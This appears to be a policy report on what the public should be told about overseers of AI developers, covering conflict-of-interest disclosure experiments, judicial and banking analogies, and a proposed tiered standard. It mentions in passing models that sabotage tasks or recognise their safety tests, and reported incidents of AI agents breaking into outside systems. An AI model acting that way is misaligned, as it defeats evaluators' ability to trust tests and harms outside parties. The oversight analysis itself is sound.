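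In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines, and he named the first replacements two days later. Medical groups sued in Boston. The following March, Judge Brian Murphy (2026) found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the new committee was probably unlawful. He wrote that, on the most generous reading, only six of its fifteen members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members had historically taken about two years, but this time it took less than four months.

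The medical groups had also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines. Murphy instead reasoned that people without the relevant expertise could not represent the range of views among experts, whatever they believed. The ruling is therefore a good precedent for requiring expertise, but weak evidence that a court could enforce a balance of opinion.

The block on 13 of Kennedy's appointees to the vaccine panel may be overturned. At a hearing on 6 October, appeal judges doubted its legal basis, and the chief judge said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address" (Cyprus Mail, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). The appeal was still pending later that month, when the government asked for new nominations, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in tdefender, a newsletter from a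 group that had tried to join the case. The committee had not met since December 2025.

An AI developer could adopt the balance plan. Anthropic's trust has an empty seat, and the trustees could publish a page describing the expertise and perspectives they lack and how they will look for them. A duty of balance would be risky for a board if anyone affected could enforce it in court. If a lawsuit suspended a safety committee for seven months, as happened to the vaccine committee, the developer might release several models in that time with nobody able to stop it.

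### Judges: announcing a view and promising a vote

The example of judges seems to be the best argument against asking overseers what they think. Both sides in a case are entitled to a judge who hasn't already decided it, and nominees to the US Supreme Court routinely refuse to say how they would rule. At her confirmation hearing in 1993, Ruth Bader Ginsburg told senators she could offer "no forecasts, no hints".

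But many American states elect judges, and voters need some way to choose between them. Minnesota let candidates campaign but barred them from announcing their views on disputed legal or political issues. Gregory Wersal, a lawyer who ran for the state's Supreme Court in 1996, handed out leaflets that criticised its decisions on crime, welfare and abortion. Somebody filed an ethics complaint. The board that handled it took no action, but Wersal withdrew because he feared further complaints could harm his career. When he ran again, he challenged the rule, and the state's Republican Party joined him.

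In *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four because it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority's opinion, thought the state had been vague about what it meant by an impartial judge:

- **Impartial between the parties.** The ban did little to achieve this, he wrote, because it restricted what candidates said about issues, not about the people who might appear in court.
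- **Without preconceptions about the law.** Scalia thought this was neither possible nor desirable, since a lawyer who reached the bench with no opinions about the law would be badly qualified.
- **Open to persuasion.** This might be worth protecting, but the ban was a poor way to do it. Judges commit themselves to legal positions in earlier rulings, books and lectures, and the ban applied only while they were candidates.

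Minnesota had a separate rule against promising how one would act in office. Nobody had challenged that rule, so the decision left it in place.

Ginsburg, by then a justice, wrote one of the two dissents. She argued that a state could hold judicial candidates to different rules from legislative candidates because judges, unlike legislators, don't represent the people who vote for them. She also thought that the ban on promises would be useless without the ban on announcing views. A candidate who could not promise to uphold a law could say that she considered it constitutional, and voters would take that as a promise. Once elected, she would know that she might lose the next election if she changed her mind, which would give her a personal stake in any case about that law. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in the other dissent that good judges must often make unpopular decisions, and that campaigning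 on one's opinions encourages voters to expect popular ones.

The distinction between a view and a promise works well for AI overseers. Lund could reasonably say she thinks there is a one in ten chance of disaster, but she should not promise to block every model the company proposes this year, because she would be deciding before seeing any evidence. Ginsburg's worry still has some merit. Christiano has said publicly that developers should stop improving their training algorithms now. He didn't promise a vote, but he might find it awkward to support such work even if OpenAI fixed its security. The next section considers whether public statements make people stubborn.

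Judges' reticence about their opinions is a poor model for a board. Unlike a defendant, who has a right to a neutral judge, a developer that wants to release a model has no right to directors who are neutral between release and delay, and Anthropic's trustees could properly choose a director because she is cautious. Judges also make up for their silence beforehand, because they normally hear arguments in open court and publish their reasons for important decisions, which a higher court can then reverse. A safety committee that neither states its members' views in advance nor publishes its reasons tells the public much less than a court does.

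### Bankers and named responsibilities

Britain's Senior Managers Regime sets rules on bankers' competence and responsibilities, but not on their opinions. Parliament created it after the financial crisis of 2008 and the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate. Regulators had struggled to punish senior bankers, partly because responsibility was so widely shared that they couldn't show who had been in charge of what. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry.

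A bank that wants to appoint a senior manager first checks the candidate and gets references covering the past six years. It then applies to the regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, with a statement of what the person will be responsible for. The regulators consider the candidate's honesty, competence and financial soundness, and may interview her. She can't start the job until they approve. If something goes wrong in her area, they can penalise her personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

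Most of the senior managers who need approval are executives, but the chair of a large bank's board and the chairs of its main committees, including the risk committee, need it too. Ordinary outside directors don't. Under an equivalent rule for AI, Zico Kolter would need approval to chair OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but Christiano could join it without approval.

In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the system's supplier was ready before he relied on its assurances. An AI safety committee runs a similar risk if it accepts managers' claims about a model without testing them.

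The public learns much less than the regulators do. An online register gives each senior manager's name, role and dates of approval, along with any disciplinary action. The application, the interview and the officials' assessment stay private. A bank can withdraw a candidate when it senses that the regulators have doubts, and outsiders may never learn about those doubts. This privacy probably makes references and interviews franker, but people have to trust the regulators' judgement without seeing the evidence.

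A statement of responsibilities would suit an AI developer's board well, and a company could publish one without waiting for a law. If Anthropic published one, it could answer the question Kevin Frazier raised about the prospectus by naming who decides whether to release a dangerous model and who can overrule them.

Approval by a regulator is less likely to come soon, since no American agency has the power to approve an AI developer's directors. Officials would also have far fewer past failures to learn from than bank supervisors do, and they might have strong opinions themselves. An administration that wanted faster AI development could reject cautious candidates as unqualified, and nobody outside government could tell if the files on those candidates stayed private.

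## Does disclosure improve judgement and oversight?

Most of the rules described so far assume that people judge advice better when they know about the adviser's conflicts of interest. Experiments only partly support this. Disclosure can improve advice when the adviser is able to avoid the conflict, but it can make advice worse when the adviser is not. Research on company boards suggests that expert directors can also improve oversight, but mainly where they have enough standing to challenge the managers.

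### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosing a conflict of interest can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Their evidence came from 147 Carnegie Mellon University students, who each acted as an adviser or an estimator. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details.

The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10 and $27. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers could examine each jar closely, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Estimators could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more, up to $5.50, when the estimator guessed too high. For about half of these advisers, a note printed under the advice disclosed this incentive.

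| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice above the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
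| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which conflicted advisers exaggerated. It also increased the errors of the estimators they advised by about 30%. Estimators earned less and advisers earned more, although the differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

With disclosure, individual guesses were the least accurate, but their average was almost exactly right because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Guesses varied more, perhaps because some estimators trusted the advice and others dismissed it.

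One weakness of the experiment is that students tended to underestimate the coins' value, so inflated advice could push a guess closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the prices of four houses. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it.

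### Why disclosure backfired

Cain and his colleagues thought that disclosure could lead advisers to exaggerate for two reasons. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel less guilty about exaggerating, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. She may also expect the listener to discount her advice and exaggerate to make up for it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in further experiments.

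Listeners discounted the advice too little. Disclosure raised the average advice about the jars by $4.00, but it widened the gap between the advice and listeners' guesses by only about $2.50. People find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, even if they know it is unreliable. In another test, Cain and Moore asked 112 students about quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Warning the students that somebody had chosen the figure to mislead them did not significantly change how much it influenced their answers.

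Suppose Maria Lund, the invented director, tells the board about her husband's stake in the data-centre firm and then argues for a contract with it. She may feel free to argue harder because she has disclosed the stake. Her colleagues will probably discount what she says, but they can't know how much to discount it.

The finding about advisers has held up better than the finding about listeners. FORRT's register of repeated experiments lists a 2019 study by the psychologist Sunita Sah as the only replication of *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Conflicted advisers again gave more biased advice when their conflicts were disclosed. Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on listeners' guesses, but when she combined her data with the original results, disclosure left listeners financially worse off.

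### When advisers can avoid the conflict

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can refuse a conflict of interest, which the advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not do.

Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned exactly how many were filled in. The listener saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the number filled in to within ten. The first experiment used 97 pairs and gave every adviser a conflict of interest by paying them $5 if the listener guessed too high, or $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Disclosure again made the advice worse, from 29 dots too high on average when the conflict was secret to 92 too high when the adviser had to disclose it.

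In a new experiment with 101 pairs, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between $5 for an accurate guess and $10 for a guess at least 100 dots too high. The $10 option gave advisers a conflict of interest, and 63% chose it when their choice would stay secret, compared with 33% when they had to reveal their choice. As a result, average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8, and the share of listeners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

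Advisers who refused the conflict of interest earned $1.79 on average, while those who accepted it earned $3.33. Most who refused gave an ethical reason. They may also have expected listeners to trust them more, so the experiment can't show how much ethics motivated their refusal.

A third experiment used 248 university alumni as advisers and let some of them choose whether to reveal their deal. Of the advisers given that choice, 24% accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 39% of those whose deal stayed secret and 16% of those who had to reveal it. Every adviser who refused the conflict chose to tell the listener, which made silence look suspicious.

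But the experimenters had told listeners when an adviser chose to say nothing. Outside a laboratory, people often miss an omission. Sah and Loewenstein pointed to films that studios release without showing them to critics first, which earn more than films with bad reviews because some people don't realise why there are no reviews. Someone reading the announcement of a director's appointment could likewise fail to notice that it doesn't mention her investments.

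The two sets of experiments are compatible because disclosure can affect both whether people take on a conflict and what they say once they have one. The coin-jar experiment tested only what advisers said. If Lund knew before joining the board that the developer would publish her husband's stake, the couple might sell it. If the developer introduced disclosure after she joined and they kept the stake, she might feel freer to favour his firm.

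The sums in these experiments were tiny, so the results are a poor guide to how a rich director would behave. Sah and Loewenstein argued that a more tempting conflict is usually also more embarrassing to disclose, so the deterrent should grow with the temptation. That is plausible for a doctor who accepts a free holiday, but less clear for a large investor, who may think that a stake in a promising company reflects well on him. Altman, for example, kept his stake in Helion even though it was publicly known.

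### How far do the experiments apply to boards?

Cain and Banker (2020) argued in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that other experiments in which disclosure had reduced bias made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In one, a listener only had to opt to punish an adviser, and the system automatically penalised the adviser if the advice had been bad. Real professionals rarely face such certain punishment, and they often believe their own advice. A doctor who isn't sure which treatment is best may sincerely prefer the one that pays her more.

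Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the argument applies well to AI. Whether safety tests justify releasing a model is often a matter of judgement, so a director with a large shareholding could honestly persuade herself that the tests were good enough. The coin-jar data faintly suggest this kind of self-persuasion, though the result could easily be chance. Conflicted advisers' private estimates of the jars' value were more than a dollar higher than other advisers', even though all of them earned a bonus for accurate private estimates.

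Reputation doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another experiment with coin jars, reports that clients' ratings restrained self-serving advisers only when the advisers didn't have to disclose their conflict of interest. When they had to disclose it, clients seemed to expect some self-serving advice, and the advice got worse.

Professional norms may matter more. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) reviewed research, most of it her own, and concluded that disclosure improves advice in professions that put the client first and worsens it in those that tolerate self-interest. If that is right, declaring an investment in AI could make one director more careful by reminding her of her duty to the public, but make another less careful because everyone on her board has such investments.

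Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. Sah and her colleagues offered people a choice between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average, and paid some advisers only if people picked the worse one. When the adviser didn't disclose this payment, 52% of people picked the worse lottery. When the adviser disclosed it, 81% did, although they trusted the advice less. They didn't want to cost the adviser money or seem to accuse the adviser of bias.

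This effect shrank when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In another experiment, 84% took the worse lottery after hearing about the conflict from the adviser, but only 52% did after hearing about it from a third party. The share also fell, from 88% to 50%, when people could change their minds after the adviser had left.

Those results support asking a conflicted director to leave the room. If Lund announces her husband's stake and stays, her colleagues may feel that voting against the contract would insult her. If the company secretary announces the stake and Lund leaves before the discussion, her colleagues can reject the contract more easily, though they will still have to face her at the next meeting.

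Even a clear disclosure may change nothing if people can't act on it. Patients, for example, may learn about a doctor's conflict of interest but find it hard to switch doctors while they are ill. Sah and her colleagues tested the effect of disclosure with just over 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital. Before their appointment, some received a letter saying that their doctor had a financial relationship worth at least $20,000 with a company. Afterwards, 57% of the patients sent the letter knew about the conflict, but they trusted their doctors as much as other patients did and were no more likely to cancel.

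Members of the public can't choose a different safety committee. But regulators, investors and journalists can put pressure on a company, and its leaders may act before that happens. Sah and Loewenstein cited Los Angeles restaurants, which improved their hygiene after the authorities required them to display hygiene grades. Disclosure of overseers' interests is most likely to work this way, by changing what directors own or whom a company appoints.

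### What happens when someone discloses an opinion?

These experiments were mostly about money, and the nearest evidence on disclosing opinions comes from surgeons. Men with prostate cancer that hasn't spread can often choose between surgery and radiation, and some surgeons tell patients that they are biased towards surgery. Sah and her colleagues studied recordings of more than 250 consultations. Six months later, 71% of the patients whose surgeons had disclosed a bias had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the others.

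Surgeons who admit a bias may differ from other surgeons in ways that explain much of that gap. So the researchers also showed about 450 men videos of an actor playing a surgeon, and randomly decided which men heard the admission. It made the surgeon sound more expert. The gap was much smaller, but men who heard the admission were still more likely to choose surgery (74%, compared with 65% of those who didn't).

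Paul Christiano's colleagues on the safety committee might similarly defer to him more if he told them that he worries more than most people because he has spent his career on alignment. Deferring would be reasonable when he is explaining a technical test, but less so when the committee is deciding how much risk the public should bear.

Stating an opinion can also affect the person who states it. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to compare the lengths of lines while other people appeared to give wrong answers. Students who had first written down and signed their own answers gave in to the majority much less often than those who had written nothing.

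Their firmness was useful because they were right. An overseer who has published her view may likewise find it easier to resist pressure from a chief executive. But she may also be slower to admit that new evidence has proved her wrong, which the experiment didn't test. Christiano raised his estimate of the danger within about two months of publishing it, so publishing an estimate doesn't always stop someone from changing it. Lowering it might be harder, because he would have to tell people he had alarmed that he now thought the danger was smaller.

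### Do named experts improve oversight?

American companies must disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert, and accounting failures eventually become public. Researchers have therefore been able to study these experts far more directly than they could study experts on AI safety committees.

In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) studied 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees before the disclosure rule took effect. They measured each company's abnormal return over three days, meaning the share price movement that the wider market did not explain. Share prices rose when the new member had an accounting background, but did not react when the new member was another kind of financial expert, such as a former chief executive. The rise was concentrated in companies that were already relatively well governed.

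This suggests that a broad definition of expertise hides a difference that investors care about. A loose label such as "AI expert" might do the same. But a share price reflects what investors expect, and investors may be wrong about whether an accountant will make a difference.

*Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2013) summarised three studies of accounting failures, all from before the rule. They covered 44 companies that had committed fraud, 87 that the SEC had taken action against, and 159 that had corrected their accounts. All three studies linked financial expertise to fewer failures.

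Badolato and his colleagues examined a later period and found that expertise deterred accounting irregularities only when the committee also had high status compared with the managers. They measured status by how many other boards people sat on and whether they had attended elite universities. The chance of an irregularity in a given year was about 2.8%, and high status reduced it by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Between 2001 and 2008, the average number of experts on audit committees rose every year while the committees' status relative to management fell. The disclosure rule had probably encouraged companies to appoint qualified people whom managers found easier to ignore.

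Counting directorships and degrees is a crude way to measure whether someone can stand up to a chief executive, but the result is still a useful warning for AI developers. If AI committees work like audit committees, the experienced executives on Anthropic's safety and risk committee will need a specialist among them, and the researchers on OpenAI's committee will need enough standing to challenge the managers.

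### The problem of selection

Companies choose their directors, so those that appoint experts may differ from those that don't. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 careful companies commit fraud, and 5% of 1,000 careless ones do. Suppose also that 800 of the careful companies appoint an expert, but only 200 of the careless ones, and that the experts have no effect on fraud. Then 18 of the 1,000 companies with an expert will commit fraud, compared with 42 of the 1,000 without one. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that experts cut fraud by more than half.

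This concern is realistic. Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, found that companies with powerful chief executives were less likely to put accounting experts on their audit committees. Selection can also make experts look worse than they are. A company that has just had a scandal may appoint an expert to fix its accounts, and the expert would then appear to have caused the problems.

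One partial solution is to compare the same company before and after an appointment. A University of Oregon dissertation, *Audit committee accounting expertise and changes in financial reporting quality*, did this and found no overall improvement in reporting after an accounting expert joined. Reporting improved more in well-governed companies than in badly governed ones. This matches the pattern in share prices and suggests that an expert makes existing checks work better but can't replace them. Badolato and his colleagues also tested whether high-status directors had avoided or left risky companies, and found no sign of it. Neither approach is as convincing as randomly assigning experts to boards, which no company would allow.

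### How could someone test this on AI overseers?

None of the experiments or audit committee studies above covered an AI developer's board, so they don't show whether an overseer's published views or expertise lead to better safety decisions. Comparing real boards would be difficult because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and their committees rarely reveal what they decided or why. Researchers also have no obvious equivalent of a corrected set of accounts to show which decisions were bad, because a developer could release an unsafe model and be lucky that it causes no harm.

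Researchers could get some of the missing evidence by simulating a release decision. They could recruit experienced company directors and AI safety specialists, and ask each privately how likely they think a catastrophe is. They would then group the recruits into committees of three and give every committee the same file on an invented model. The researchers would plant evidence of a serious flaw in the file, such as signs that the model had recognised its safety test, so they would know that a good committee should find the flaw and delay the release.

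The researchers would randomly decide which committees included a specialist and, separately, which committees' members had to publish their views on AI risk before reading the file. Halfway through, they would give some committees new evidence that made the model look safer, and the others new evidence that made it look more dangerous. Comparing how members responded would show whether publishing their views had made them less willing to change them.

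If 40% of committees without a specialist found the flaw and 60% of committees with one did, the researchers would need about 95 committees of each kind, or 570 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding 95 AI safety specialists would be the hardest part, though not impossible.

A simulation can't reproduce the pressure of a real decision, in which a delay might cost billions of dollars and anger people the directors see every month. Developers could record each safety committee member's vote and reasons at the time, and publish them two years later with dangerous technical details removed. Researchers could then compare the votes with what each member had said before joining. Because there are so few companies, it might take a decade to learn much about overseers in general, but the public would learn something about particular overseers much sooner.

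## What can stakeholders reasonably expect to be told?

A fact about an overseer is worth publishing if it could change someone's decision. Investors, employees, regulators and the public make different decisions, so they need different facts.

### What each group has to decide

Investors deciding whether to buy a developer's shares, or how to vote them, need some idea of whether the overseers would accept a delay, because a delay would cut this year's revenue and a disaster could ruin the company. Sharma suggests checking whether anyone has the authority to pause a release, whether the company has the money to sustain the pause, and what happens to managers who ignore it. Fortune (2025) reported that safety decisions must come before financial ones at OpenAI, so the value of its shares may depend partly on what the overseers count as a safety decision.

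Anthropic's outside investors have little influence after they buy shares. The founders control general shareholder votes. Sharma found that outside investors can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if, alone or as a group, they have held 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that would take roughly $150 billion of shares if each share carried one vote. Most investors therefore need to learn about the trustees and directors before they buy.

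Employees decide whether to join a developer, whether to stay, and whom to tell about a safety problem. An engineer who finds a flaw in a test needs to know which overseer could understand it and whether that person depends on the chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had to choose within days between Altman and directors who had explained little.

Regulators need more detail than anyone else because they decide how far to rely on a company's own checks and where to investigate. They need information about overseers' finances and some evidence that a safety committee can assess the tests it receives.

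Members of the public don't choose an AI developer's directors, but they can support stricter laws or accept the developer's claim that it supervises itself well enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that all the main ways corporate law holds directors accountable push them towards stockholders' financial interests. Disclosure law similarly favours stockholders, so people who own no shares but could be harmed by a dangerous model need information that it was never meant to give them.

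### Why ask overseers what they think?

*Safety researchers should take public stance* makes a related case about staff at AI developers. One person objected in a reply that the case depended on pushing for a ban on superintelligence, which they thought was politically hopeless. Asking directors for their views doesn't depend on pushing for a ban, because people can want to know how directors will use their power whether or not they support one. The arguments about directors that follow, and the standard based on them, are this report's proposal, not a summary of anyone's published position.

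An overseer's judgement is often the last safeguard. When OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee considers halting a model that has passed the company's risk thresholds, its members have no written rule to follow and must decide how much risk is too much.

Seeing the same evidence doesn't make people agree. Suppose Maria Lund, the invented director, and a colleague read that a model completed 300 test runs without sabotaging its work. They are considering two possibilities: that it sabotages 1% of its tasks, or that it never does. Beforehand, Lund thought there was a 20% chance that it was a saboteur, and her colleague thought 1%. A saboteur of this kind would have only a 5% chance of producing 300 clean runs, so both should worry less. By Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability, Lund's estimate falls to:

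(0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 1.2%

Her colleague's estimate falls to about 0.05%. Lund still thinks sabotage is roughly 24 times as likely as her colleague does, and she might vote to delay a model that he would release. If the model could have recognised the tests, the clean runs are weaker evidence and both estimates should fall less.

The obvious worry is that lawyers would turn any required statement into a slogan. Announcements already contain plenty of these. When Vas Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board, he said that the company was "setting the standard for how AI should be developed to benefit humanity", according to Anthropic. The best protection is to ask specific questions: what the person fears, what would make them delay a model, what they can't judge alone, and where they disagree with the company. Lund might write:

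> I think there is about a one in ten chance that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2050. Most of that risk comes from systems that do AI research with little supervision. I would vote to delay a model if our testers had good reason to think it had recognised their tests, even if the delay cost us a year's profit. I can judge whether our emergency procedures would work, but I rely on others to tell me whether a test of the model's intentions is sound. I disagree with the company's view that we can fix most problems after release.

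A lawyer could cut the last sentence, but readers would notice if no director ever disagreed with the company about anything.

Even a frank overseer will probably hold something back, and readers will always have some reason to suspect that they have left out the worst. In the comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one person pointed out that Paul Christiano had softened his tone because he was now a director, and thought readers should infer what he would otherwise have written. Another thought the statement was still starker than his earlier writing. A third had resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre where Christiano's ideas are influential, because they took his tie to OpenAI as a commitment not to discuss AI companies honestly. That interpretation seems harsh, since he had just written that OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk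 to an acceptable level.

### Would it turn appointments into tests of belief?

Outsiders can't fully assess an appointment without knowing the person's views. When Narasimhan joined the board, Neil Buddy Shah, the chair of Anthropic's trust, said the trust's role was to appoint directors who would responsibly balance the company's commitment to stockholders with its public mission. Narasimhan's career is good evidence that he can run a regulated business, but it doesn't show how he would weigh a year's revenue against a small chance of catastrophe.

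Developers already treat an overseer's outlook as relevant when it suits them. When OpenAI announced that Helen Toner was joining its board, Greg Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI" (OpenAI, 2021). The OpenAI Foundation cited Christiano's concern about catastrophe when it appointed him, and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". If a developer describes its overseers' views only when those views make a good impression, readers will get a flattering picture of the whole board.

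Boards may not know their own members' views either. In autumn 2023, the accounting firm Grant Thornton polled directors at a conference attended by members of about 1,000 boards, mostly of ordinary companies. Fortune (2024) reported that only 12% of the boards had discussed their beliefs about AI in depth with management. Having to write a paragraph each would at least give directors a reason to start that conversation.

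Publishing overseers' views could lead campaigners or investors to block anyone with the wrong opinion. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and closed it about a week later, after employees protested against the appointment of Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank. They objected mainly to her positions on transgender rights and immigration. A developer can reduce this danger by asking only about the risks the person will oversee and publishing the answer only once she takes office. It should also not require any particular answer or a numerical estimate.

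Appointing bodies already choose people partly for their beliefs, but they do so in private. Publishing those beliefs would let outsiders see, for example, that a trust had picked four directors in a row who thought the danger from AI was remote. Publication would not fully remove the risk of skewed appointments, because a developer under pressure from investors might quietly stop appointing people who would have to say publicly that they were worried.

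### Could overseers still change their minds?

A dated statement lets people compare what an overseer says with what she later does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records how Sam Altman's statements changed. In 2015 he said AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world. In 2023 he urged senators to introduce licensing and outside audits. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may have had good reasons for changing his mind, but people can ask him why only because his earlier statements are on record.

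Other overseers have made far fewer public statements to compare. The institute lists Adam D'Angelo as the only outside director of OpenAI who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. When Christiano joined the safety committee in September 2026, its chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI didn't answer TechCrunch's request for his opinion of its approach, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

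Such comparisons could make overseers stubborn, since people tend to stick to answers they have put their names to. Overseers should therefore give opinions, as judges may, but never promise to vote a particular way. They should also date their statements and say what evidence would change their minds. This would make it easier to revise their views without seeming to retreat, though lowering a published estimate would still be awkward.

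### Candour, lawsuits and threats

Boards need private discussions, because a director who expects to read her words in a newspaper will ask fewer naive questions and make fewer accusations. OpenAI's employees avoided a Slack channel about Helion for a similar reason. If an overseer writes a statement from public information, before she sees the company's secrets, it doesn't reveal any private discussion. She could later update it to say that her view had changed and that some of the reasons were confidential, although at a listed company she would need legal advice first.

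Companies also fear that a victim's lawyer would quote a director's estimate as proof that the company knew its product was dangerous. A newspaper headline can add to that problem, as Raj's about Christiano did. But Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation already acknowledge publicly that AI could be catastrophic, so one more director's opinion adds little evidence of what they knew. Lawsuits can also uncover private opinions, as Ilya Sutskever found when lawyers questioned him about his memo on Altman.

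In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, though it can still mislead investors if the document omits important facts about the opinion's basis. Lund would therefore face little legal risk if she sincerely thought a disaster unlikely and one happened. She would face more if she had said she would delay a model that recognised when it was being tested, and then approved one without explaining why. One benefit of asking for her views is that she would then have a reason to explain such a change.

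Strong opinions can also attract abuse. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) labels an overseer a "doomer" in announcing her appointment. That label is mild, but someone who might delay a product worth billions, or who says in public that a 1% risk of catastrophe is acceptable, could receive threats. A published entry should never include a home address or the names of children. If an overseer faces a credible threat, the appointing body should be able to withhold her statement and tell the public that it has done so. Even with these protections, disclosure might deter some good candidates.

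### Do decisions matter more than opinions?

Some people who want safer AI would rather judge companies by what they do. Christiano and Toner both want outsiders to be able to check how developers behave. If a company overrides a pause, Sharma wants it to name the person responsible and record the reasons before the release. An overseer's opinions matter little if managers can ignore her, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the trust agreement became public, warned that the real distribution of power in an AI company may not match what is on paper.

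This view is mostly right. A reliable record of decisions would be more useful to the public than a set of personal statements. But safety committees rarely publish their votes, and evaluators see only part of what happens.

Good results are also weak evidence of good decisions when disasters are rare. Suppose a reckless committee approves ten releases, each with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. It would still have a 60% chance of avoiding one (0.95^10). A careful committee that approved ten releases, each with a 0.1% chance, would avoid one 99% of the time. A clean record is therefore less than twice as likely under the careful committee as under the reckless one. The record would be far more informative after a disaster, but the public would learn this too late to prevent it.

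Overseers still have to use their judgement after an audit. An auditor might estimate that a model has a 2% chance of helping someone build a biological weapon, but the overseers must decide whether 2% is acceptable. Their statements can give outsiders some idea of how they would decide before the first vote, and a record of votes would show whether they meant what they said.

### A standard in three tiers

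Most elements of a reasonable standard already exist in law or practice somewhere. In the table, "proposed" marks information that no rule described so far requires overseers of AI developers to provide.

| Information | Who should receive it | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| Career and outside posts | The public | Law for directors of listed companies, though it leaves out some posts; common practice for other overseers |
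| Relevant expertise, and what the person can't judge alone | The public | Listed companies must explain why each director should serve; admitting gaps is proposed |
| Appointing body | The public | Listed companies must disclose arrangements under which someone else selected a director; Anthropic names the trust in its announcements |
| Material interests | The public | Law for directors' shares in their own listed company and for senior US officials' assets; proposed for directors' shares in rivals and suppliers |
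| Recusals | The public | Practice in a few cases, such as OpenAI's Reddit deal; proposed as a routine |
| A short reasoned statement on the risks the person oversees | The public | Volunteered by Christiano; the National Academies disclose committee members' past positions; proposed as a requirement |
| Detailed finances, including close family's | A regulator or the appointing body | Law for many US officials; proposed for overseers of AI developers |
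| Assessment of competence, with references | A regulator or the appointing body | Law for senior managers of British banks; proposed for overseers of AI developers |
| Discussions, drafts and notes | The overseers only | Normal practice on boards, though courts and investigators can obtain them |

The public needs the names of any developers, rivals, suppliers and large customers in which an overseer or her close family has a material interest, with the value of each interest given in broad bands. The bands should go much higher than those on American officials' forms. The public doesn't need to know about her house or pension.

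The second tier works only if the recipient is independent of the people it examines. Anthropic's trustees could examine the directors they appoint, but someone else would have to examine the trustees. OpenAI's two boards overlap too much to examine each other, so the California Attorney General would be a better recipient. For other developers, an outside law firm could do the job until a regulator has the power to, although a firm that depends on the developer's fees would have its own conflict of interest.

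### Two entries in the public tier

Christiano and Narasimhan both sit on safety committees, but the public knows quite different things about them. The table uses facts available by late November 2026. Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates Narasimhan's appointment to 14 April.

| | Paul Christiano | Vas Narasimhan |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Director of the OpenAI Foundation; member of its safety committee; non-voting observer on the company's board | Director of Anthropic; member of its safety and risk committee; chair of its compensation committee |
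| Appointing body | Foundation announced it; the people who chose him are not named | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
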